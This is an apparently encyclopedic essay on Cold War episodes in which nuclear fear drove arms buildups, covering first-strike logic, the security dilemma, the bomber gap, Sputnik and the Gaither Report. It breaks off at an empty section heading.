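# Cold War Episodes in Which Nuclear Fear Led to Arms Buildups

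## Nuclear forces, first strikes and the two kinds of fear

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and between the alliances they led, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Both powers built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and negotiated limits on them, but several times between the mid-1950s and the 1980s, fear of nuclear war pushed Washington, Moscow or NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe, towards building more. Some of these alarms became known as the bomber gap, the missile gap and the window of vulnerability. The usual worry was that one side might soon be able to destroy the other's weapons before they could be used. That risk depends on the types of weapons and where they are based, and few of the alarms were about the number of bombs alone.

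### Bombers, land-based missiles and submarines

In the early 1950s a nuclear attack across the oceans meant an attack by long-range bombers, which took hours to arrive and which commanders could call back. Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), described the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a warning and came home unless they received an order to go on. Wohlstetter worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, and he worried that bombers spent most of their time parked. According to congressional hearings in 1956, American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and some flew without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the force was in the air at any moment.

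An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach the other superpower's territory. It arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, so a leader needs much firmer evidence before launching one than before sending up a bomber. The first models needed a countdown and burned liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the missile for long. Later ones used solid fuel and stood ready in underground concrete silos. A silo protects a missile from anything but a near-direct hit, so accuracy matters more against silos than against cities. A miss of two or three miles hardly matters when the target is a large city, but it may leave a buried missile undamaged.

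Submarines carry missiles too, beginning with the American Polaris around 1960, and are protected because the enemy does not know where they are. Wohlstetter thought them promising but warned that an attacker could jam or destroy the communications that would carry the order to fire. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that one side's ICBMs can attack the other side's ICBMs, but a submarine's missiles are of little use for hunting submarines. Either navy could therefore add missile submarines without endangering the other's submarines.

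### What makes a first strike tempting

A first strike is an opening nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Such an attack requires aiming at weapons rather than cities, which is called counterforce targeting. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. Deterrence depends on this capability because, as Wohlstetter put it, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it."

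An invented example shows how little we can learn from the totals. One country has 100 missiles, each with an even chance of working and hitting its target. Its rival has 100 bombers, parked ten to an airfield, and a single hit destroys every bomber on the field. The attacker fires four missiles at each of the ten airfields. The chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, so on average about six bombers survive, and the attacker still has 60 missiles to threaten the rival's cities. In the table, only the number of bombers or their location changes.

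| The rival's force | Missiles fired at it | Average number surviving | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bombers on ten airfields | 40 | about 6 | 60 |
| 200 bombers on the same ten airfields | 40 | about 12 | 60 |
| 100 bombers in 100 separate shelters | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 weapons hidden at sea | 0 (no known target) | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the exposed force adds about six survivors. Spreading out the original 100 adds 44, and the attacker has to use its entire arsenal to do even that much damage. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), estimating that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a ten per cent chance of survival.

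Dispersal costs money, though. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an enemy missile that could destroy it on the ground cost perhaps sixteen million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better. He also listed successive hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear besides surviving an attack. It had to operate in peacetime without ruinous expense or accidents, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy targets that might be in shelters. A weapon that failed at any one of these had no deterrent value.

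The exposed force in the first row tempts both sides to strike first. The missile owner can nearly disarm its rival by doing so. The bomber owner knows this, and on a doubtful radar signal has to choose between launching 100 aircraft now and perhaps having six later. The missile owner knows its rival faces this choice, which gives it another reason to hurry. Schelling compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

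Schelling then worked out how strong that fear has to be. Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also thinks there is some probability *P* that the other will attack for no good reason, through madness or a mistake. If an attempted surprise succeeds with probability *Q*, the same for both sides, and otherwise yields 0, then:

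- waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *PQh*;
- attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*Qh*.

Waiting is the better choice as long as *P* is less than 1 − *Qh*. If *h* is one half and surprise is certain to succeed, the limit is 0.5. If well-protected forces cut the chance of success to one in ten, the limit rises to 0.95. A government could then be almost sure that its rival was about to act irrationally and still have no reason to strike first.

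He found that mutual suspicion escalated only when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. He had expected each round of "he thinks we think" to raise the danger a little, but with two purely rational sides, either *P* was over the limit for one of them and both attacked, or it was under and neither did. A radar crew that has grown more afraid of missing an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, and will more often mistake a seagull for a bomber. That makes its country more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side's radar crew a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

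It is less certain how far this describes real governments. Jervis thought leaders in the 1950s had not fully understood how exposed their forces were and that the decade would have been more dangerous if they had.

Large, roughly equal nuclear forces can be more stable than small ones. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, over 2,400. Schelling called this too simplified to serve as a strong argument for arms races, and in the 1970s better accuracy and MIRVs (several separately aimed warheads on one missile) shifted the advantage back towards the attacker. Each buildup therefore needs to be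 judged by how it affected the survival of forces on both sides.

### The security dilemma and the problem of knowing

A security dilemma is usually defined as a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Even a country that wants only to be safe will alarm its neighbours if the weapons it buys could also be used against them. John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority over them gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and do the same, so nobody ever has enough. Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows worries only burglars.

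A government may buy more ICBMs only to ensure that enough survive an attack, but its rival sees more missiles aimed at its own silos. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is severe when attacking is easier than defending and when the same weapons serve both purposes, and that it nearly disappears when both sides rely on submarines. Sebastian Rosato gives technology less weight, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete.

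The dilemma is also hard for the governments caught in it to recognise. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss, and that if conduct alone revealed the motive, governments would see their predicament and try to deal with it. Political scientists have two rival models of what follows. In the spiral model, insecure states misread each other's defensive measures. In the deterrence model, an expansionist state moves when it doubts its opponent's strength.

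American leaders had very little information about Soviet forces beyond the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which gave the agreed judgments of the US intelligence agencies and noted any dissents. The CIA later published one from March 1956 on the Soviet ability to attack the United States up to mid-1959. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the army, the navy and the air force were among those who concurred in it. The estimate described the evidence as "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". It filled the gaps with judgments about what Soviet leaders would believe they needed, and warned that it could not be said with confidence that the Soviet Union would have the forces described. This approach was reasonable when Soviet secrecy hid bases, factories and deployed weapons, but it meant that a figure for future bombers, which looked like a fact about capability, rested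 partly on a guess about intentions.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the catastrophe

Two kinds of fear recur in these episodes. Rival-directed fear is about what an adversary intends or will soon be able to do, and the natural response is to strengthen one's own side. Shared-catastrophe fear is about an outcome that would ruin both sides, whoever caused it. The natural response to that is a joint limit.

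Both kinds of fear were present by the 1950s. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, likened the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Wohlstetter reported that some version of this view was prevalent, and he thought it encouraged a dangerous complacency. It implied that no one would attack because mutual destruction was certain, so the West could stop worrying about its airfields. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett had even asked how little effort would keep global war abolished. Wohlstetter replied that "extinction" needed analysis. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Its leaders might some day expect to lose fewer than that if they launched a surprise attack, and might see worse risks in holding back,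 for instance if revolt was spreading through their satellite states. His argument was about what a Soviet planner could rationally choose, and it was not evidence that any Soviet leader was considering an attack.

The same person can hold both fears. Wohlstetter spent most of his essay on a Soviet surprise attack, but he also warned that scattering nuclear missiles among the European allies would measurably raise the chance of accidental war. Schelling connected the two fears more closely. He suggested that Americans should perhaps not want to be the only ones with invulnerable missile submarines, because a Soviet government confident that its own forces would survive had less reason to attack early. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), he proposed that enemies might cooperate to make each other's retaliatory forces safer.

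Others saw the same vulnerability but drew a different conclusion. The editors who introduced Air & Space Forces Magazine's version of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed that the force left after an attack was what counted, but they concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". So the two fears tend to favor different policies, but neither dictates one. A worried government could protect its existing bombers, buy many more, or negotiate, and might well do all three at once.

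The cases from the bomber gap to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, are also limited as evidence, because they include only alarms that were followed by a buildup. They can show how fear led to more weapons, but not how often it did, or how many scares ended in a treaty or simply faded.

In April 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China, *NSC 68* gave an early American statement of fear directed at a rival. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, oversaw the drafting of this secret paper for President Truman. *NSC 68* attributed to the Kremlin a "fundamental design" to subvert or destroy the governments of the non-Soviet world, and expected the Soviet Union to be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped earlier American policy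 towards Moscow, disagreed. According to Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, he thought that Stalin had no grand design for world conquest and that Stalin feared overextending Russian power. Truman did not adopt the paper at first. He signed it in September, and *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, credits the Korean War, which broke out in June, with changing his mind. Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* puts the request for the military services at under $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and at more than $60 billion in 1951. Because the war was under way, nobody can say how much of that increase the paper would have brought about by itself.

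## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

In the mid-1950s many American officers and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. This expected shortfall, known as the bomber gap, never appeared. The belief centred on two aircraft that Western air forces called the Bison and the Bear. The Bison was a four-engine jet that looked comparable to the new American B-52, and the Bear was a turboprop. Older Soviet bombers worried Washington less. They could reach North America only on one-way missions, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates.

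Such fears predated the bomber gap. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a weapons-policy blog, traces them to 1948, when a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. Verrier (2023), in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, dates American overestimates of Soviet air strength to the early 1940s.

### Ten aircraft over Moscow

The May Day parade of 1954 included a single Bison. A year later, Western observers watching rehearsals for the next parade saw as many as ten flying in formation. Until then, analysts had expected series production to begin in the third quarter of 1955 and only 50 jet heavy bombers to be in service by mid-1957. A briefing for the National Security Council on 27 April 1955, the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), shows how the Air Force revised that forecast:

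1. If ten Bisons could fly together, at least 17 must exist.
2. If 17 existed, production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had thought.
3. A production line that had started then would turn out 55 aircraft by the end of 1955.
4. If output climbed to a peak of 13 a month by the end of 1957, the total by then would be 247.

Only the ten aircraft had been observed. The rest came from assumptions about how many bombers can fly on a given day and how quickly a factory can increase production. The discarded forecast turned out to be much more accurate. In May 1957, the CIA's Board of National Estimates put the number of Bisons in operational units at 35 to 45 (*Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*).

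In the best-known story about the bomber gap, according to the CIA history, the Soviet air force flew the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations at the 1955 Aviation Day display. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and because part of any bomber force is always out of action, analysts could assume a total of up to 40. A page later, though, the same history attributes the shock to the May Day display and places the Bear's first appearance at the Tushino air show in July. The July date is also uncertain, because the April briefing mentions a new four-engine turboprop bomber at the May Day rehearsals.

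Later accounts mostly place the repeated fly-past in July, but they disagree on the details. Arms Control Wonk describes ten Bears and Bisons passing the stand six times. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*, an article on an aviation company's website, describes ten Bisons flying past and then returning with eight more, so that observers counted 28. It adds that historians still argue about whether the Soviet Union meant to deceive anyone. July is the more likely date for a repeated fly-past, but the forecasts had begun to climb in April, after observers saw ten bombers in the air at the same time.

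The trick, if there was one, also mattered less over time. On 26 April 1956 observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air at once. *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a CIA study of whether Moscow might be fooling the intelligence agencies, cited that sighting. The agencies thought it unlikely that a hoax had inflated their count of current bombers, because Moscow had passed up easy ways to push the number higher and the newest evidence had led the agencies to lower it.

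### From a count to a forecast

The larger error was in the forecasts. The March 1956 estimate, NIE 11-56, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of that year and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957) raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

The agencies had some evidence for a buildup. By their count, the number of Soviet bomber regiments had grown from 48 to 61 between January and October 1956, newer aircraft were replacing old ones, and there were signs of work on in-flight refuelling. But no one had seen a Soviet plan for 800 heavy bombers. The agencies acknowledged in their deception study that the forecast depended more on "deduction and argument" than on tangible evidence. They reasoned that the Soviet Union needed a powerful force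 able to strike across the oceans, that for some years only bombers could provide it, and that it would therefore build bombers. An American airman quoted in Time's *What Red Airpower* described Soviet weapons research in similar terms: "They simply lay down their requirements, and the Kremlin approves."

This reasoning made the forecast hard to disprove. Current strength played only a small part in it, so a hoax about that strength would hardly have changed the forecast, and a lower count than expected did not reduce it much. The agencies saw the danger and wrote that they could not rule out "self-deception", to which Moscow might have contributed.

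The army's intelligence chief dissented from the January 1957 forecast, mainly because of the production rate it required. To get from 40 Bisons in October 1956 to 500 in mid-1960, the Soviet Union would have to add more than ten a month. The evidence indicated that production had been steady for some time at two or three a month. Reaching ten would mean converting factories that were making other aircraft. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. Even his lowest figures were too high, because he too assumed that production would at least continue at its existing pace.

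The Soviet heavy bomber buildup did not continue. In their January 1957 forecast, the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would probably not cut back its heavy bombers until it had a substantial ICBM force, which they did not expect before mid-1960. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders were never satisfied with the Bison and by the late 1950s had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. They were willing to wait for missiles without a large bomber force, a choice American analysts had considered unlikely.

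| When the forecast was made | What American analysts expected |
|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 |
| April 1955 (Air Force) | 247 Bisons built by the end of 1957 |
| March 1956 | 700 Bisons and Bears in service by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | 800 Bisons and Bears in service by mid-1960 |
| 1957 (NIE 11-4-57) | 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 |
| December 1958 (NIE 11-4-58) | 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 |

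According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. The agency's *Revision of Estimated Soviet Strength in Heavy Bombers* (August 1962) gives 100 to 120 Bison bombers and tankers and 70 to 80 Bears. Both counts total 200 aircraft or fewer, about a quarter of the 800 forecast in January 1957. The 1954 forecast, made before the alarm, was close to the number of Bisons the Soviet Union eventually built.

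The agencies had reasons to guess high. In the deception study, they wrote that overestimating Soviet strength could strain the economy and make the West needlessly cautious, while underestimating it might at worst lead to defeat in war. The Soviet Union had also started building the Bison earlier than they had expected. These reasons justified some precautions, but they would have applied just as well if the agencies had published a wide range. Because the agencies gave a single figure of 800, the president and his advisers could not tell how much of it was a safety margin.

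### Hearings and more B-52s

The political response began within weeks of the 1955 rehearsals. The Press (1955), a New Zealand newspaper, reported on 21 May that Senator Stuart Symington wanted the Senate to investigate whether the United States was in danger of losing its air supremacy. Senator Henry Jackson supported him and urged the Defense Department to put the number of weapons ahead of their quality. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters it was "just not true" that the country had lost its lead "in a twinkling".

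Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, got his hearings in 1956. The best-known witness, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told the senators that under existing plans the Soviet Union would have the stronger long-range bomber force by about the end of the decade. The administration raised planned B-52 production from 17 to 20 a month, and Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested for the next budget year. Not all of that money was for B-52s, but by Wohlstetter's estimate of squadron costs, the full sum would have paid for a little under two squadrons of heavy bombers, with their tankers, for five years.

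The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s, several times the number of Soviet heavy bombers. The alarm explains only part of this, because the B-52 had first flown in 1952 and the Air Force already planned to buy hundreds. Putting more bombers on the same airfields also didn't address the weakness that worried Wohlstetter. More aircraft looked like the obvious answer to the senators because they were mainly comparing the size of the two fleets.

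### What the U-2 could and could not settle

While Congress was debating the budget, the CIA was preparing to photograph Soviet bases with its new U-2 spy plane, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights over the Soviet bloc, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that photo interpreters found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases photographed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. According to the same account, the White House used them to refuse further Air Force requests for B-52s to "catch up".

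That account goes too far in saying that the interpreters had ended the controversy by late August 1956, since the forecast of 800 bombers came nearly five months later. Empty bases were good evidence against a large existing force, but, as the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out, they did not by themselves settle the question of production. An analyst who believed that the Soviet Union needed hundreds of heavy bombers could accept the photographs and still expect the bombers later.

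Follow-up flights were also scarce. The Soviet Union had tracked the U-2s on radar and protested, and Eisenhower feared provoking it. According to the CIA's 1992 history of the U-2, no U-2 flew over Soviet territory between 10 July and 20 November 1956. In December, after Air Force reconnaissance jets photographed Vladivostok and Moscow protested again, Eisenhower banned flights over communist countries. In May 1957 he agreed to resume some, but by then the main targets were missile and nuclear sites.

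Analysts learned more about future Bison numbers by studying the only plant that built the bomber, at Fili in Moscow. The CIA issued a photographic brief on the plant in December 1956 and published *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* in October 1957. A 28-page study of Bison production there followed in May 1958. Floorspace helps to limit how many large aircraft a plant can assemble at once, and counts of bombers reaching their units show whether the plant is near that limit. Using both, analysts could test the assumed production rates that had supported the forecasts since April 1955.

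US intelligence agencies were slow to correct their bomber estimates. In a May 1957 memorandum, the Board of National Estimates counted 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, compared with an earlier forecast of about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of that year. The board wrote that the Soviet programme had "again lagged" and doubted that 800 bombers would be in service by mid-1960. But it advised against publishing a separate correction, because it wanted several more months of evidence and preferred to address such a "contentious" subject in the regular yearly estimate. Twelve days later, the agencies were still using 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in their deception study.

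The yearly estimate, NIE 11-4-57, lowered the forecast for 1960 to between 400 and 600 heavy bombers and tankers, but the services disagreed about it. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, the Navy favoured the bottom of the range, and the Air Force maintained that the figures covered only bombers, so tankers would make the total force larger. The forecast finally fell to a realistic level in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1958-1963*, which the agencies approved on 23 December 1958. The agencies now believed that the Soviet Union had probably decided within the past year or so against a rapid buildup of its existing heavy bombers.

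### Why the correction did not prevent the next alarm

When the CIA began to give out lower Bison production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal that they came from U-2 photographs. Some members of Congress therefore suggested that someone had inflated the earlier figures to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money. Even within the CIA, many analysts who would have benefited from the photographs did not have clearance to see them. The public saw only that officials had contradicted one another, and could not learn that better evidence had disproved a frightening forecast.

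The explanation for the missing bombers was also alarming. If the Soviet Union had stopped building bombers to concentrate on missiles, then a small bomber force was a reason to expect a large missile force. This reasoning was partly correct. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the missile gap, describe how the belief in a large Soviet bomber force gave way to evidence that Moscow was concentrating on strategic missiles. But American analysts again had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union would build or how soon.

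John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the last two yearly estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. He found them generally consistent except on long-range bombers, where the forecast for 1960 had dropped from 400–600 to 100–200. In the new estimate, the agencies also judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, possibly a year sooner.

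## Sputnik and the Gaither Report, 1957–1958

On 21 August 1957 the Soviet Union flew an ICBM over its full range for the first time, and announced the test within a week. The public reaction in the United States was mild. In a New Yorker cartoon, a well-off woman told her husband that everyone had done well that week, since the Russians had the ICBM and the Americans had the Edsel, a new Ford car. On 4 October a version of the same rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and the American public mood changed. A month later Eisenhower told his advisers he had heard that fear had spread through the population.

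### What the launches proved

The two launches proved that Soviet engineers could build a rocket powerful enough to reach the United States, but not that it could deliver a nuclear warhead there. A satellite does not have to survive re-entry or come down near a target, and the dummy warhead in the August test had broken up on its way down. Nobody could tell from the launches how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, or how soon.

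At a conference with Eisenhower on 29 October 1957, the physicist Isidor Rabi reported that the Soviet ICBM warhead seemed to have a defect, according to the *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. His committee of scientists wanted to start on a missile defence at once, mainly for the bomber bases, and to consider stopping nuclear tests before the Soviet Union could correct the fault. A test ban would have limited both countries, but the committee's reason for it was to keep the Soviet Union behind.

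In early February 1958, the chemist George Kistiakowsky gave Eisenhower a fuller comparison of Soviet and American missiles, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. He thought the Soviet Union was about a year ahead in ICBM propulsion, a year behind in warheads and somewhat behind in guidance. Its stronger rockets partly made up for its warheads because they could carry an older, heavier bomb. Eisenhower answered that the American deterrent would hold until an enemy could destroy most of the bases simultaneously. Herbert York, another scientist at the meeting, pointed out that an attacker could wait until it was ready to do that.

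Soviet ICBM testing had also slowed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, Allen Dulles told the Council on 16 January 1958 that there had been no test since early September. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that the missile was in trouble. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Soviet Union might just be content with its results.

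### From fallout shelters to bombers

The Gaither Report, the most influential American study of the danger of nuclear attack, began as a study of shelters and was nearly finished when Sputnik went up. In December 1956 the head of civil defence had proposed a national shelter programme costing $32 billion over eight years. The proposal led the National Security Council to order four studies in April 1957, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 359th NSC Meeting*. One went to a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had run the Ford Foundation. When he fell ill in September, Robert Sprague, the head of an electrical company, took over.

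More than ninety people took part, including Paul Nitze, who had overseen *NSC 68*; Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's U-2 programme; and employees of Boeing, Lockheed and Raytheon. Their report of 7 November 1957, usually called the Gaither Report, appears almost in full in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

Gwertzman (1973) wrote in the New York Times article *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* that the panel had widened its mandate. Its main task was to compare ways to protect civilians, and its instructions mentioned the deterrent value of American forces only as an addition. The panel put deterrence first. Its members judged that air defences gave the public little assurance of protection and that civil defence gave no significant protection, so people's safety depended on deterrence by the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which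 operated the bombers. Since a surprise attack might destroy SAC on the ground, they concluded that protecting its bombers was the best way to protect the public.

The panel assumed that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Its members had found no evidence since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", a wording that put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted it. They estimated that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing one and a half times as fast. They thought Soviet military spending might be double American spending within a decade if it kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed flat. They also thought the Soviet Union had enough material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons and had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs. They took the small number of long-range jet bombers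 it had built recently as a sign that it was shifting its effort to missiles.

From these premises they drew up a timetable:

- **Until 1959 or early 1960**, a surprise attack by either side's bombers might almost completely disarm the other. Putting SAC on alert would cure the American half of this problem.
- **From then until 1961 or 1962**, the Soviet Union would probably have a significant ICBM force. The United States would probably have no such force, no radar warning of missiles and no hardened bomber bases. The panel called this "a very critical period for the U.S."
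- **From then until the early 1970s**, both sides would have large missile forces, and an attack could be decisive against a country without fallout shelters.
- **After that**, more accurate missiles and better defences would chase each other without end, in an "extremely unstable equilibrium".

The dates depended on "Assumed Russian Programs", a phrase from the timetable's heading. The panel complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. That was sound advice, but the lack of facts fits poorly with the panel's warning that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country failed to act at once. As with the bombers, the critical date was partly a guess about what Soviet leaders would choose to build.

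The panel divided its recommendations into two priority levels. Measures of "highest value" would cost $19 billion over five years and would protect SAC, speed up American missile programmes and strengthen forces for small wars. Measures of "somewhat lower than highest value" would cost another $25 billion, most of it for a nationwide system of fallout shelters. The panel estimated that about half the population would be casualties in a medium-sized attack without protection, and that the shelters would save nearly half of those people. Together, the measures would have added almost a third to a $38 billion defence budget in 1961, the most expensive year.

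### The meeting of 7 November 1957

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records the preview of the report that Eisenhower heard on 4 November. Gaither told him that an enemy could destroy the bomber force on the ground that day. Eisenhower thought American forces were stronger than the group suggested, because overseas bases spread the bombers out and let the United States threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected the critical period in about five years, not two. He agreed that SAC should disperse, but gave shelters a fairly low priority. It bothered him that democracies seemed to pay for defence only in a crisis, because he did not think "government by crisis" was the right way to run a democracy.

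The full council met three days later. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows the meeting was for information only. After the panel's presentations, Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, said its members had reached their grim conclusions reluctantly.

Eisenhower then asked how much of the national output Americans could be expected to give up over several years. He also asked whether the panel was proposing to bring back the government controls on the economy that his administration had removed on taking office. He told the council that it must neither panic nor become complacent.

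Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected to the panel's concentration on military strength. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. If Americans built shelters that the British and French could not match, he said, Washington could write off its European allies. But he emphatically agreed that the United States needed to preserve its deterrent.

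Eisenhower said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the panel's whole programme, whatever it did to the people, but that his own government could not. On other occasions he warned of a "garrison state", a country that gives up its freedoms in order to arm. The phrase is not in the record of this meeting, but he showed the same worry when he asked about economic controls.

Afterwards a smaller group went to the president's office. Sprague told them how few SAC bombers could have taken off within the likely warning time on a recent day when the force was not on alert. The published summary does not include the number. Sprague added that SAC had improved since then but that the weakness still needed to be fixed urgently. Eisenhower thanked him, and the meeting ended without further discussion.

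### What Eisenhower's government adopted

Two months later, the departments reported on the panel's 26 recommendations. The table compares some of these recommendations with the plans in the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*.

| Measure | What the panel wanted | Plans in January 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers ready to leave on warning of a bomber attack | possibly 500 | 157, rising to 515 by mid-1959 |
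| American ICBMs by mid-1963 | 600 | 130 |
| Intermediate-range missiles by the end of 1960 | 240 | 120 |
| Submarines carrying Polaris missiles | 18 | 3 in the budget, more under study |
| Blast shelters for bombers | for a large part of the force | none |

The Defense Department rejected only the blast shelters outright, because they would not protect the runways. It accepted the bomber alert almost in full but planned barely a fifth of the ICBMs the panel wanted. SAC expected to need until mid-1960 to put one-fifth of its force on 15 minutes' notice, a quicker alert meant to guard against missiles. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, estimated that the department's extra spending was perhaps half what the panel wanted, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 January.

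Eisenhower said at the same meeting that the alert and the power to retaliate interested him most. He asked General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how long it would take to get 15 B-52s off a single base. Twining said about 20 minutes in ideal conditions. Eisenhower was much less comfortable with producing missiles that had not been fully tested.

On 16 January the council declined to start a national shelter programme. The official decision listed cost as a consideration but not the determining one. Members were more worried about losing allies and drawing money and attention away from retaliation. Eisenhower also saw no use in planning a recovery after 100 million casualties. Strauss warned that if shelters did strengthen deterrence, the Soviet Union might be tempted to strike before Americans had finished building them. John Foster Dulles remarked that perhaps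 the two powers should agree not to build any. Nobody took this up, and in March the council settled for research and a few prototypes, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records.

### The leak

At the end of the November meeting, Eisenhower asked how long the report's contents would stay secret. Later that month, after questions from reporters, the White House confirmed that the panel existed. On 20 December the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Chalmers Roberts, "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril", which contained most of the panel's recommendations. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, a page on a University of Oregon website, reproduces it.

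James Hagerty, the White House press secretary, denied that the report described a weak country. The N.Z. Press Association's *Strength of U.S.* quotes him as insisting that the report "says just the opposite". He was partly right, because the panel believed that the United States could already make a decisive nuclear attack. But the panel had also written that the Strategic Air Command was vulnerable to surprise attack and would soon be in much greater danger. Hagerty's denial covered only American strength "at this time" and addressed neither warning.

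Lyndon Johnson's Senate subcommittee on military preparedness asked for the report, and the LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025) records that the White House blocked the request on 3 January. The senators already knew most of the facts about Soviet forces. Allen Dulles had checked the text against his own closed testimony, and in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary* (1957) he found few significant additions. The senators had not seen the panel's comparison of the two sides or its timetable. Vice President Richard Nixon thought the timetable was the only part that would be dangerous to publish. He also said that the press accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report, which was an argument for releasing at least the recommendations.

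Eisenhower refused to publish the Gaither Report, and so did John F. Kennedy after him. Newspaper readers learned from a leak that a secret panel foresaw disaster, but they could not see how much of the forecast rested on assumed Soviet programmes, or that an alert would fix the most immediate weakness. Gwertzman wrote that the concern expressed in the report helped create the belief in a missile gap by the 1960 election. The leak probably helped, but Sputnik had already made that belief easy to hold, and no one can separate the two effects.

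### A safer deterrent and a larger arsenal

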